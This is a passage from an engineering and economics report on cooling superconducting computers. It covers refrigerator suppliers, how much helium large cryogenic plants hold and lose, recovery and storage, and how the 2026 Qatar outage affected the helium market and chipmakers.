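A 4,000-watt unit would cool four of imec's machines if imec's estimate of their heat is right. If the arithmetic alone gives off 5 to 10 kilowatts, a single machine would need two or three units. European companies remain well ahead in the largest sizes, since each of the Large Hadron Collider's eight refrigerators removes about 18 kilowatts at 4.5 K. But a first superconducting data center would not need a refrigerator that large, and European companies no longer lead in capacity for plants of 1 to 4 kilowatts.

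China caught up quickly. In 2021 a refrigerator from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Technical Institute of Physics and Chemistry passed its official review with a cooling capacity of 2,500 watts at 4.5 K. This was a national research achievement at the time. Within about five years Fullcryo, the company the institute is behind, was advertising a larger refrigerator for sale abroad.

Efficiency and reliability are harder to judge because the advertisement gives no electricity consumption, operating hours or failure record. It claims "near-zero helium loss" and stable long-term operation. It describes certain 20 K machines, including a 10-kilowatt one, as "field-proven", but not the 4,000-watt unit. A plant that needed 600 W/W instead of 400 would still use far less electricity than any cryocooler. Frequent breakdowns would be more serious, because one failure can stop the whole computer.

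### What is hard to copy

A cryocooler is easy to take apart, and its basic cycle has been public since around 1960, so its makers' advantage is their ability to build thousands that all last. Testing whether a new seal survives 10,000 hours takes nearly 14 months, and if the design fails near the end, testing a replacement takes another 14. Sumitomo has done this testing for four generations of 4 K coolers, with laboratories in Japan and the United States and tens of thousands of machines in the field to learn from.

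MRI companies have been demanding more reliability from cryocoolers. Lei and colleagues explain that the newest scanners hold a few liters of helium or less, where older ones held a thousand or more. Without a large helium bath to keep the magnet cold, a scanner has little protection when its cooler stops. Sumitomo responded with compressors that monitor themselves and report faults over a network. It also tests its cold heads in strong magnetic fields, which affect the magnetic materials in the regenerator.

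A computer builder could accept a less reliable cooler than a hospital can, because spare units can cover for one that fails and technicians are already on site. If a competitor's coolers lasted half as long as Sumitomo's, they might have no chance in the MRI market but still be good enough for a data center.

The hardest components of a helium plant to copy are the turbines, which must spin at very high speed in cold gas for years without oil getting into the helium. Much of the remaining equipment comes from the wider refrigeration industry. Fermilab's 625-watt plant, for example, uses two screw compressors from Mycom, a Japanese brand found in industrial cold stores. The plant maker has to match the turbines, heat exchangers and controls to the customer's load, including while the system cools down or recovers from a fault. Makers learn much of this from previous plants, so Linde's 500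 installations give it an advantage.

Experience building refrigeration plants for particle accelerators is less of an advantage in the market for superconducting computers. Crispel and colleagues, who work for one of the two most experienced companies in the world, list a refrigeration unit that meets the computer industry's reliability standards among the problems still to solve. Accelerators can schedule months of maintenance each year, while Hansen and Tatkowski's target for a quantum data center allows about 95 minutes of downtime a year. Linde, Air Liquide and Fullcryo will all have to redesign their plants to include spare compressors and turbines that can take over before the computer warms up.

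## How much helium a machine holds and loses

A new refrigerator must be filled with helium before it can run, and its owner then has to replace whatever escapes. Some helium escapes routinely, through small leaks and during maintenance. Accidents are rarer, but a single accident can empty a plant in hours. The owner buys the first fill only once, so the losses determine how long the machine could run if they could no longer buy helium.

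### Closed and open cooling

Cryocoolers and helium plants recirculate their helium in a closed loop. The gas has to be very clean, and Cryomech specifies 99.999% pure helium for its coolers.

In open cooling, a laboratory buys liquid helium, pours it into an insulated vessel called a cryostat and lets it boil. Dilution refrigerators depended on regular deliveries of liquid helium until builders added cryocoolers in the early 1990s, as Hansen and Tatkowski recall.

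Some laboratories still work this way. At Fermilab, staff in a hall with four cryostats test superconducting cables and coils with liquid helium from 500-liter vessels and have vented the gas into the air. Porwisiak, White and Hansen (2025), in *Helium recovery system at IB3A*, report that the hall used between 7,500 and 46,763 liters of liquid a year from 2019 to 2023. The highest figure is equivalent to 5.8 metric tons.

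A computer that gave off 1 kilowatt of heat at 4 K could not run on deliveries of liquid helium. It would boil off about 1,400 liters an hour, or 12 million liters a year. Each liter becomes about 0.75 cubic meters of gas at room temperature, so the yearly total would be 9 million cubic meters. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary, estimates world production at 190 million cubic meters in 2025. One machine would use nearly 5% of that, which would cost about $110 million a year at Goodin's base price of $12 per cubic meter.

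### How much gas a cryocooler holds

Bluefors' *PT425 Pulse Tube Cryocooler* gives a line length of 20 meters and, for a 60-hertz supply, a filling pressure of 16.6 bar above atmospheric. At that pressure, the lines and compressor cabinet would hold at most about 0.9 kilograms of helium, even if the cabinet were an empty tank. The motor, oil and heat exchangers take up most of the cabinet, so the real charge is probably nearer 0.1 kilograms, or 0.6 cubic meters of gas at atmospheric pressure.

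The 371 PT425s needed to remove 1 kilowatt would then hold about 220 cubic meters of helium gas, equivalent to 300 liters of liquid. The machine would need some more helium to carry heat from the circuit boards to the coolers.

Servicing can use more gas than the coolers contain. Sumitomo's *F-70H and F-70L Helium Compressors Service Manual* describes how to flush out contaminated gas. The technician vents the compressor almost to atmospheric pressure, refills it to 15.2 bar, runs it for less than a minute, and repeats this ten times. That takes roughly ten times the compressor's charge, perhaps 5 cubic meters. A set of 500 RDE-418D4s needs 146 compressor services a year. Flushing the gas at every service would vent some 700 cubic meters, more than twice what all 500 coolers hold. Most services should not need flushing, and the technicians could collect the gas instead of venting it.

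### What large plants hold and lose

The best records come from CERN, the laboratory that operates the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *First results of the cryogenics operation from the LHC physics Run 3* (Delprat, Bradu and colleagues, 2024) gives the accelerator's working stock as 150 tons of helium. In 2022 the LHC consumed 900 kilograms a month, or 3 to 4 kilograms a day for each running plant. At that rate, it would lose about 7% of its stock in a year.

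*Cryogenic operational experience from the LHC physics run2* (Brodzinski, Bradu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the LHC's helium losses fell from an average of 25% a year in the first run, which ended in early 2013, to 11% in the second, from 2015 to 2018. Staff tracked the inventory continuously, used scripts to check the calculations, tested the storage tanks for leaks, and looked for helium in the tunnel and in the ventilation air of surface buildings.

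CERN receives more helium each year than it loses. A normal year of physics requires seven containers of 4.5 tons each, or 31.5 tons. CERN empties the magnets every winter and lacks room for about 20 tons of the helium, which it usually sends to outside storage. If the deliveries include the return of that helium, the remaining 11.5 tons is close to the yearly loss.

Long shutdowns use more helium. In 2020, after the accelerator's second long shutdown began, CERN restored its stock by retrieving 83 tons and adding 50 tons of new helium. Some of the new helium may have enlarged the stock, which Brodzinski, Bradu and colleagues had put at 130 tons, rather than replaced losses. Even so, the 50 tons equaled several years of ordinary leakage.

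LCLS-II, the accelerator at SLAC, holds 4 tons of helium and loses far more for its size. *First-Year Operation Overview of the SLAC LCLS-II Cryoplant* (Fauve, Apte and colleagues, 2025) reports that helium takes up 7% of a yearly budget of about $15 million, mainly because of losses during outages. If all of that 7% is spent on gas, it would buy about 7 tons at the $18 a liter that Fermilab's test hall paid in 2023, or 15 tons at Goodin's base price. The plant would then be replacing its whole inventory two to four times a year.

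Fermilab's Tevatron, the largest American collider until it closed in 2011, was also leaky. *Operations Aspects of the Fermilab Central Helium Liquefier Facility* (Geynisman and Makara, 1996) reports an average loss of 1,000 liters a day while the system was running, not counting power cuts. Over a full year that would be 46 tons, more than three times what the site's storage tanks could hold.

| System | Helium held | Loss in a year of operation | Share of inventory |
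|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, first run | 130 t | about 32 t | 25% |
| LHC, second run | 130 t | about 14 t | 11% |
| LHC, 2022 | 150 t | about 11 t | 7% |
| LCLS-II | 4 t | 7–15 t (estimated from its budget) | 180–370% |
| Tevatron, 1990s | 12.7 t of storage, plus the ring | about 46 t | – |

A small plant will probably lose a larger percentage of its helium than the LHC does. The LHC's magnets hold nearly 19 tons for each of its eight plants, so a leak of 3 or 4 kilograms a day hardly matters there. A plant with 1.25 tons would lose about its whole inventory every year to the same leak. A smaller plant has fewer compressors and seals, but its leak is not necessarily proportionally smaller. Engineers at Fermilab once measured 7.9 liters of gas a minute escaping from the system that served the D-Zero particle detector, which would come to 0.7 tons over a year. Compared with these figures, the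 "near-zero helium loss" that Fullcryo advertises in Cold Facts would be unusual.

### How the helium escapes

Helium atoms are small enough to slip through gaps that would stop most other gases, and a large plant has thousands of joints, valves and seals. Some of the leaks at LCLS-II came from broken sight glasses (windows for checking fluid levels) and relief valves that did not close properly after opening.

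Relief valves release helium gas when the pressure gets too high, which happens within minutes or hours if cooling stops. LCLS-II's liquid helium could boil away in 5 to 10 hours. If most of the machine's 4 tons of helium is liquid, this would produce 110 to 220 grams of gas a second, but the recovery compressors can take in only 40. The compressors also need electricity, and power problems caused 76 of the plant's 124 days of downtime between March 2022 and June 2024.

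A data center could avoid many of these losses with backup power. LCLS-II's compressors draw 4 megawatts, which is expensive to back up. A plant that removes 1 kilowatt of heat needs less than half a megawatt, and data centers routinely install generators larger than that.

Maintenance loses helium because air gets into any part that technicians open. Before reconnecting the part, they pump out the air, refill with helium, and repeat until the gas is clean enough. White, Theilacker and Barba (2023), in *Conservation of Helium while Maintaining High System Purity*, estimate the contamination left after N cycles, in parts per million, as

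contamination = (P_end / P_start)^N × 10⁶,

where P_start and P_end are the pressures before and after pumping. Suppose a 10-cubic-meter volume has to get below 50 parts per million. Pumping down to 150 millibars each time takes six cycles and 51 cubic meters of helium. Pumping down to 5 millibars takes two cycles and 20 cubic meters. Pumping for too long also wastes helium, because air leaks in and undoes the earlier cycles. White and colleagues recommend plotting the pressure on a logarithmic scale and stopping when the line starts to bend.

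Superconducting logic would largely avoid the problem of quenches, in which part of a magnet stops superconducting and its stored energy heats the helium. During the LHC's 2021–2022 training campaign, a typical quench of one main magnet released 14 megajoules. In the imec design, one flux quantum at each of the 5 × 10¹¹ junctions would store a total of about 50 nanojoules of magnetic energy.

Even a quench need not waste helium. In the LHC, safety valves open into a return pipe nearly 3 kilometers long, which holds the gas until the compressors can take it back (Brodzinski, Claudet and colleagues, 2017, *LHC cryogenics*). The helium is harder to contain when a quench damages the machine. *LHC cryogenic system adaptation and recovery after a major insulation vacuum breakage* (Bradu, 2025) describes a quench in July 2023 that cracked a flexible metal joint and let helium into the vacuum that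 insulates the magnet.

A computer's cryostat would also rely on a vacuum for insulation. If air or helium leaks into the vacuum, heat flows into the cold parts and the liquid helium boils very quickly. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), on a proposed successor to the LHC, describes a helium recovery system that handles power cuts and stuck valves but not vacuum failures. Vacuum failures produce gas too fast for that system, so the design relies on relief valves and burst discs, which are metal membranes that rupture at a set pressure.

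CERN's *Revision of the LHC Helium WG Recommendations* (2025) gives maximum leak rates of 100 grams a second for a broken instrument tube and 1 kilogram a second for a broken pipe. At those rates, a plant holding 1.25 tons of helium would empty in about three and a half hours through the tube or 21 minutes through the pipe.

A small fault can also empty a plant of helium if nobody notices it. At TRIUMF, a Canadian particle physics laboratory, a valve broke off beside a compressor and the plant lost all its helium. The compressor kept running for about two hours until someone came in. Staff then purged the system three times and ran the new gas through a purifier for weeks.

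### Recovering helium

Laboratories that use open cryostats can collect the gas and liquefy it again. *Lecture 10*, from an online course on superconducting electronics, sets out the usual chain:

1. A large bag collects gas from the cryostats at atmospheric pressure.
2. A compressor pumps it into steel cylinders at 200 to 300 bar.
3. A purifier removes air and moisture, often by passing the gas over cold charcoal, which traps the impurities.
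4. A liquefier turns the clean gas back into liquid.

For its test hall, Fermilab designed 283 meters of pipe over the roofs to carry helium to a purifier in another building. It ruled out collecting the gas in a bag because there was no space for one, moisture could contaminate the gas, and moving the helium by trailer would cost too much. An analyzer checks the gas for nitrogen before recovery begins, and if contamination rises sharply, the system vents the gas to protect the clean supply. During a quench, some helium will still escape through relief valves.

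How much helium a laboratory recovers depends on its equipment and how carefully its staff work. Quantum Design Europe's *Facts about Helium* puts recovery at 70–80% for the simplest systems, because gas escapes when staff transfer liquid between vessels. The University of Basel recovered 78–86%, depending on the year, according to *Reducing the hydrogen content in liquid helium* (2020). The Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron research center in Grenoble, recovers 95–96%. Mendes, Baudoin and colleagues attribute this to the daily work of staff, who weigh the liquid before and after each use and have gas meters on every instrument to help trace losses.

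The equipment is affordable for a large laboratory but needs maintenance. The National Academies' *Selling the Nation's Helium Reserve* (2010) priced a complete mechanical liquefier at about $1 million and assumed that the laboratory would still replace 10–15% of its helium each year. Li's *Update on helium recycling* (2026) reports that a compressor filter lasted about 70 operating hours. It also reports that, after a series of power cuts, the compressor failed to stop when its gas balloon was empty and drew air and oil into the system.

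These recovery rates apply to each use of the helium, so they are not comparable with a closed plant's yearly losses. A 1-kilowatt plant with 10,000 liters of helium would boil and reliquefy the equivalent of its inventory every seven hours, or about 1,200 times a year. If it recovered 95% each time, it would have to buy some 600,000 liters a year. To limit its yearly loss to 10% of its inventory, it can lose no more than 0.008% on each pass. The plant therefore has to pipe the cold vapor straight back to the refrigerator. Its purifiers and recovery compressors are for repairs and breakdowns.

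### A plant with 10,000 liters

Ten thousand liters of helium is a generous allowance for a 1-kilowatt machine. LCLS-II holds about 0.2 kilograms of helium per watt of cooling at 4.5 K. At that ratio, a 1-kilowatt machine would hold less than 2,000 liters, and the rest would be a reserve for breakdowns.

The 10,000 liters of liquid helium weigh 1.25 tons and make about 7,500 cubic meters of gas, or 0.004% of world production in 2025. At Goodin's base price, that gas would cost $90,000, compared with roughly $3.6 million for the refrigerator. Delivered liquid costs more, and at $18 a liter the first fill would cost $180,000.

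A thousand such plants would need 7.5 million cubic meters of helium for their first fill, or 3.9% of one year's production. The table adds yearly losses. A loss rate of 10% a year would require performance similar to the LHC's, 50% is close to the D-Zero leak rate, and 300% is in the range estimated for LCLS-II.

| Yearly loss | One plant | Share of world production | A thousand plants |
|---|---|---|---|
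| 10% | 750 m³ | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 3,750 m³ | 0.002% | 2% |
| 100% | 7,500 m³ | 0.004% | 4% |
| 300% | 22,500 m³ | 0.012% | 12% |

At any of these rates, a single plant buys too little helium to show up in world statistics, though the demand from a thousand badly run plants would be noticeable.

Hospitals have far more helium than one plant would. Ten older MRI scanners, each holding a thousand liters or more, contain as much as a plant. Goodin attributes 15% of American helium use to MRI, which would be 7.7 million of the 51 million cubic meters the US consumes each year. That is about enough for the first fill of a thousand plants.

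Chip factories need a continuous supply of helium because they use it mainly as a process gas, and much of it leaves with the exhaust. Goodin puts semiconductors, fiber optics and controlled atmospheres together at 17% of American use, or 8.7 million cubic meters a year. A factory that used 1% of that would need 87,000 cubic meters a year, enough for the first fill of 11 plants.

### A ten-year stockpile

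If the plant lost 10% of its inventory a year, ten years of losses would equal its first fill of 7,500 cubic meters. At 100% a year, the stockpile would have to hold 75,000 cubic meters (12.5 tons), which would cost $0.9 million at the base price.

Helium is simplest to store as gas in steel tanks. *Lessons Learned About Helium Cooling of Large Cryogenic Systems* (Perin, 2025) reports that CERN's gas tanks hold 44 tons in 15,200 cubic meters, or 2.9 kilograms per cubic meter. At that density, each of CERN's largest tanks, at 250 cubic meters, holds about 0.7 tons. Covering ten years of losses would take two of these tanks at a 10% loss, nine at 50%, 18 at 100% and 52 at 300%. Cylinders at 200 bar take up about a tenth of the space, and about 800 standard 50-liter cylinders would hold 7,500 cubic meters.

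Gas tanks need no power and can store helium for years if they do not leak, but they are bulky, and storing a lot of helium in them is expensive. Barranco-Luque and Tavian explain in *Gaseous Helium Storage and Management in the Cryogenic System for the LHC* that when the LHC was under construction, its designers expected to need 100 tons of helium but provided gas storage for only half of it. CERN has since added tanks for 90 tons of liquid helium, and Perin lists a strategic reserve of 20 tons.

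Liquid helium takes up much less space than the gas, but it evaporates. Air Liquide (2026) specifies an evaporation rate of less than 0.5% a day for the storage tank it sells with its refrigerators. At 0.5% a day, a tank that vented its gas would lose more than 80% of its contents in a year. Transport containers are no better for long storage. The four that CERN rented in the winter of 2022 could each stand for about three weeks before the pressure rose too far.

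An owner can keep liquid helium for years only by connecting the tank to a working refrigerator. About 500 liters of a 12.5-ton stockpile would evaporate each day. Returning the cold vapor to the refrigerator would add roughly 15 watts to its load, or 1.5% of the capacity of a 1-kilowatt machine. If the refrigerator broke down for a long time, the owner could lose both the stockpile and the computer's own helium, unless there were enough empty gas tanks to hold both.

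## Where helium-4 comes from and what shortages have done

A closed-loop plant rarely needs new helium, but when it does, its owner has to buy in a market that has had five shortages in twenty years. About a third of the world's helium comes from one industrial site in Qatar. Since March 2026, a war has kept most of that helium from reaching customers, including factories, hospitals and laboratories.

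### How helium forms and how companies extract it

Almost all the helium in the ground comes from radioactive decay. When an atom of uranium or thorium decays, it ejects two protons and two neutrons bound together. These pick up a pair of electrons from the surrounding rock and become an atom of helium-4. An atom of uranium-238 produces eight helium atoms as it decays to lead, but after 4.5 billion years only half the atoms in a sample have started to decay.

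Helium rises through pores and cracks in the crust, and some of it gets trapped in pockets on the way up (NPR, 2026). A layer of salt or dense shale that holds back natural gas can also hold back helium, so drillers usually find the two together. Helium that isn't trapped reaches the air and eventually escapes into space. Air contains only about 5 parts per million of helium, so a plant would have to process about 190,000 cubic meters of air to get one cubic meter of helium.

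Natural gas is a much richer source. Portfolio-Pplus' *Helium*, a market overview, gives a typical range of 0.04% to 3%. Qatar's gas is near the bottom of that range. Its plants can liquefy about 77 million tons of natural gas a year, or roughly 105 billion cubic meters, and Goodin puts their helium output at 63 million cubic meters, which is 0.06% of the volume. Nobody would drill for helium that dilute, but a plant that makes liquefied natural gas (LNG) has already done much of the work of separating it:

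1. The plant removes water, carbon dioxide and sulfur compounds from the raw gas.
2. It cools the gas to about −162 °C. The methane liquefies, while the helium and some of the nitrogen remain as gas.
3. Further cooling condenses most of the nitrogen and leaves crude helium. In the United States, this is usually 60% to 80% pure.
4. Adsorbent beds trap most of the remaining impurities. The product, Grade-A helium, is at least 99.997% pure.
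5. A refrigerator with expansion turbines, similar to the helium plants that cool accelerators, liquefies the helium for transport.

Many American producers extract helium from gas bound for pipelines rather than ships, and different companies often handle different steps. In 2025, by Goodin's count, nine American plants made crude helium, four others bought it and purified it to Grade-A, and five did both steps themselves. Another eleven sold helium gas of more than 98% purity.

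Helium is a byproduct for most of these companies. At Goodin's base price of $12 per cubic meter, Qatar's yearly output is worth about $760 million, while its LNG brings in something like $40 billion. Demand for natural gas therefore determines how much helium Qatar produces, and a high helium price does little to increase production. Some deposits contain helium mixed with nitrogen or carbon dioxide instead of natural gas. Producers there can respond to the helium price, but they are still small.

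### Forty-five days in a container

Helium crosses oceans as a liquid in vacuum-insulated tanks the size of a shipping container. The ones that supply CERN hold 4.5 tons each, equivalent to 27,000 cubic meters of gas. Qatar's normal output would fill about 2,300 of these tanks a year, or 45 a week. One tank would fill three of the 1-kilowatt plants described earlier, with some left over.

Because these containers have no refrigerator, the heat that slowly leaks in boils some of the helium and raises the pressure until a valve has to release gas. Odd Lots' *Now There's a Helium Shortage and It Affects More Than Balloons* (2026), a podcast episode with Nick Snyder of the producer North American Helium, puts the time before venting at roughly 45 days, about twice the limit for CERN's rented containers. A late container still has most of its cargo when it starts to vent, but an importer cannot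 build a reserve by leaving full containers in a yard.

When a producer stops, customers keep receiving containers that are already at sea, so several weeks can pass before anyone runs short. Recovery is also slow, because the empty containers have to return to the plant, and any that have warmed up need extra liquid helium to cool them before they can be filled. NPR reported that deliveries could take weeks or months to return to normal after the fighting ends.

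### Who produces it

Goodin's figures for the US Geological Survey (USGS) are standard. Reserves are deposits that companies could extract profitably today, while resources also include known deposits that may not be profitable to extract yet.

| Country | Output in 2024 (million m³) | Output in 2025 (million m³) | Share in 2025 | Reserves (billion m³) | Resources (billion m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
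| United States | 80 | 81 | 43% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Qatar | 64 | 63 | 33% | "large" | 10.1 |
| Russia | 17 | 18 | 9% | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| Algeria | 11 | 11 | 6% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Canada | 6 | 6 | 3% | – | 2.0 |
| China | 3 | 3 | 2% | – | 1.1 |
| Poland | 3 | 3 | 2% | 0.02 | – |
| World | 183 | 190 | 100% | – | about 40 |

The American figure includes some helium extracted in Canada. South Africa has reserves of 0.4 billion cubic meters and started producing in 2025, but its output is too small to show in the table.

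Known helium resources of about 40 billion cubic meters would last 200 years at the present rate, but the supply is vulnerable because so much of it passes through a few sites. Three plants at Ras Laffan, an industrial city north of Doha, produce all of Qatar's helium. Wyoming alone provides 20% of the world's helium, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). That would be nearly half of the American total.

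Russia could in theory produce much more helium than it does. According to Portfolio-Pplus, Russia's Amur plant, near the Chinese border, is designed to produce 60 million cubic meters a year, more than three times what the whole country produced in 2025. Running the plant at full capacity would add enough helium to replace about two thirds of Qatar's output. But the United States and the European Union ban imports of Russian helium, and Russia began limiting its own exports in April 2026. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026), a Canadian Press article, reports that Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy sites have reduced supply further.

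### Distributors, caverns and the federal reserve

Few users buy helium from the company that produced it. A handful of industrial-gas companies, including Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products and Messer, buy most of it under long-term contracts. They own the containers, move the liquid into smaller vessels and deliver it. Reason's *Iran War Leaves Helium Supply Chains Up in the Air* (2026) notes that most helium is sold under contract, so the spot price reported in the news applies to only a small part of the market.

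In a shortage, distributors put their customers on allocation, which means each customer gets a percentage of the amount in its contract. The percentage depends on what the helium is for. Hospitals might get everything they need, chipmakers usually get a high percentage, and party balloon sellers might get nothing, according to the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth, quoted by Béchard in Scientific American.

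Distributors can also draw on helium stored as gas in underground salt caverns. Salt is tight enough to hold helium, and the gas does not boil away as liquid helium does. Petroni and Orru reported for Dow Jones, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, that Linde opened a cavern at Beaumont, Texas, in 2025 with a capacity of more than 3 billion cubic feet. That is 83 million cubic meters, or about 16 months of Qatar's output. The cavern had been open for little more than a year at most when the war began, so Linde probably had not filled it. Air Products also has a cavern at Beaumont, and there are large ones in Germany and Russia.

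The US government used to keep a helium reserve in the Cliffside field, a porous rock formation near Amarillo, Texas. Congress ordered the reserve privatized in 2013, and the government completed its sale to Messer in 2024, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). Goodin now lists the government stockpile as "None".

Critics of the sale are partly right that the reserve would have been useful in 2026. The field supplied 18 million cubic meters in 2023, a tenth of world output, and 13 million in 2024, according to USGS (2025). But only about 50 million cubic meters remained, less than one year of Qatar's production. The sale left that helium in the ground. The main change is that Messer, rather than the government, now decides when to sell it and to whom.

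### The four earlier shortages

People in the trade number the shortages, and Kornbluth calls the present one "helium shortage 5.0" in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). The earlier ones are less well documented. realpriceofrisk's *Helium*, an anonymous newsletter, gives a short history of them, and the National Academies' 2010 study of the federal reserve covers the first.

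| Years | What reduced supply | What happened to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | New plants in Algeria and Qatar started late or ran below capacity | Almost half of about 40 American research programs had their supply interrupted, some for weeks |
| 2011–13 | Breakdowns and maintenance at American plants, and lower gas production in Europe | Prices rose, but releases from the federal reserve softened the shortage |
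| 2018–20 | A blockade of Qatar by its neighbors in 2017, then production problems elsewhere | Prices rose by up to 50%, although the pandemic reduced demand in 2020 |
| 2021–23 | Explosions at the new Amur plant in October 2021 and January 2022, and a long stoppage at the federal reserve in 2022 | Distributors rationed deliveries, and some university laboratories paused experiments |
| 2026– | War in the Gulf | Spot prices doubled, then tripled |

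These shortages lasted between one and three years and ended when broken plants restarted, new ones opened, or demand fell. Small research groups suffered repeatedly because they buy little helium, have few alternatives, and rank below hospitals and chipmakers when distributors ration it.

The 2017 blockade came closest to the present crisis in scale. Qatar's plants shut down because they could not ship containers by the usual route through neighboring countries, but the plants restarted within weeks. In 2026 a similar share of world supply has been missing for nine months.

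The market was in fairly good condition when the war began. World output had grown from 176 million cubic meters in 2023 to 190 million in 2025, mainly because Russia more than doubled its production. A loss of this size during the 2021–23 shortage would probably have been much worse.

### What happened at Ras Laffan

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. Reports give different dates for the loss of Qatar's helium because Iran attacked Ras Laffan more than once and QatarEnergy, the state energy company, sent separate notices to different customers.

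Fortune (2026) reports that Qatar halted production of LNG and "associated products", which include helium, on March 2 after Iranian drone attacks. Two days later, Qatar declared force majeure, which excuses a supplier from its contracts because of events beyond its control. New strikes on March 18 and 19 caused the lasting damage. Imaging Technology News' *Helium Crisis Presents Potential MRI Challenges* (2026) attributes the shutdown to missile strikes, but production had stopped more than two weeks before the heaviest damage.

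MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026) mentions a force majeure notice first issued in April. That notice was for Edison, an Italian utility, and is separate from the general declaration on March 4.

The strikes hit two LNG trains (complete production lines) and a plant that turns gas into liquid fuels. The two trains made about 17% of Qatar's LNG. QatarEnergy estimated in March that the damage would cut its yearly helium exports by 14%, or about 9 million cubic meters. That is less than 5% of world output, so even if repairs take years, the damage alone would not cause a severe shortage.

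Most of the loss comes from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. An LNG plant that cannot ship its product soon fills its storage tanks and has to slow down or stop, which also cuts its helium output.

A restart seemed close in June. The United States and Iran were negotiating, and QatarEnergy was sending empty tankers back through the strait for the first time in months. gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the undamaged trains could return to full output within a month.

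But the strait did not reopen. Qatar had exported only 18 LNG cargoes by the end of August, compared with 509 in the same period of 2025, according to MarineLink. In late September, The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reported that Ras Laffan was running at reduced capacity, with shipments to major customers suspended into November and early December.

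The force majeure was therefore still in place in late November. Qatar's helium output for that month does not appear to be public. On December 5, Saad al-Kaabi, the head of QatarEnergy, said he expects the damaged trains to return between mid and late 2029, and that the force majeure on them will last until then (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). He said the company will keep extending its other notices for as long as the situation in the strait requires.

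If Qatar had exported no helium from March 2 to early December, the world would have lost about 47 million cubic meters, a quarter of a normal year's output. The loss was probably somewhat smaller, because Qatar could have trucked some helium containers through Saudi Arabia. Trucking is not practical for LNG, so helium exports may have fallen less than LNG cargoes, which fell 96%.

Kornbluth told Marketplace in October that the shortage would likely end "tomorrow" if the strait opened. Prices might well drop that fast, but deliveries would take longer. The undamaged trains need about a month to reach full output, and the containers then need several weeks to reach Asia or Europe. Karen Hui of the Asia Pacific Foundation, a Canadian research group, told Krugel that Qatar would probably not restart fully until it trusted that the strait was safe.

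### Prices and the switch to American helium

Spot prices rose immediately. Kornbluth told Reason in mid-March that they had gone up 70% to 100% in a week, while NPR reported a rise of up to 50% at about the same time. Such differences are normal because helium has no public exchange and its price comes from a few private deals. By late June, observers quoted by Petroni and Orru said the spot price had more than doubled early in the war. In October, CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026) reported a further rise.

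Customers with contracts paid much less. In SAN's *From party balloons to MRI scans*, William Halperin, a physicist who runs the cryogenic facilities at Northwestern University, said a supplier's March 25 notice raised the price by 10%, effective immediately.

Asian chipmakers were the most exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. Customs statistics often group helium with neon, krypton and xenon, so helium's share alone could differ. Qatar is not known as a producer of the other three, which suggests that the helium share was at least as high.

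By July the United States had become the largest source of rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, reported a sharp rise in American shipments of these gases, according to Petroni and Orru.

American exports could replace only part of what Qatar used to sell. The United States exported 38 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, so a 70% rise would add 27 million a year, less than half of Qatar's output. American producers cannot increase production that fast, so the additional exports would have to come from storage or from helium that would otherwise go to American customers.

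More American supply is on the way, but slowly. Six small operations began producing in 2025, and Blue Spruce Operating plans a large plant in Wyoming. Kornbluth told Marketplace that the biggest hurdle for start-ups is raising money, because they have no revenue yet. They also face the risk that the strait reopens and the price falls before their first delivery. The US decision in October to list helium as a critical material should make federal financing easier to get.

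### Why chip factories kept running

Chip factories use helium mainly to carry heat away from silicon wafers. During etching, for example, a wafer lies on a cooled plate inside a vacuum chamber while hot, electrically charged gas removes material from its surface. The wafer touches the plate at only a few points, and almost no heat crosses the gap between them in a vacuum, so the machine feeds in a little helium. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and does not react with the wafer. Factories also use it to carry other chemicals into the chamber and to find leaks.

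Béchard reports that other industries have built systems to capture and reuse helium, but chipmakers have not invested in the pipes and machinery because helium has always seemed cheap enough to throw away.

Estimates of the chip industry's share of helium demand vary widely. Krugel gives 10% to 15% of world demand. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply-chain analyst at Moody's, told Petroni and Orru that chip companies use about a quarter. Goodin's 17% covers only the United States and includes fiber optics and other uses. The industry's share of world demand is probably between 10% and 25%, or 19 to 47 million cubic meters a year.

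In March many people expected chip plants to close, and the Odd Lots episode included a warning that they would have to. Snyder's company, however, sells helium and profits when buyers worry about supply. After ten weeks of war, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. In June, Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, expected no significant impact, and the European companies Infineon and STMicroelectronics said their production was unaffected.

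Petroni and Orru give several reasons for this. Chipmakers have long-term contracts with several suppliers, who can send helium from other countries when one source fails, and the factories had stocks on site. Fortune reported in March that Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, probably had several months' worth. Hui, by contrast, told Krugel that chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea tend not to keep much in reserve. No factory is known to have closed, which supports Petroni and Orru's account, at least for the largest companies.

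Underground storage gave distributors more time. Quinn-Barabanov said in June that existing caverns held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. If the industry does use a quarter of the world's helium, the caverns held at least 47 million cubic meters, enough to replace Qatar's entire output for nine months. If the industry uses only 10%, the minimum falls to less than four months of Qatar's output.

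Chipmakers can also outbid almost everyone else. All the helium they use costs $230 million to $570 million a year at the base price. No chipmaker would stop a factory to avoid paying triple that price, because the industry's total would still be only $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion, or about 0.1% to 0.2% of its nearly $800 billion in sales in 2025.

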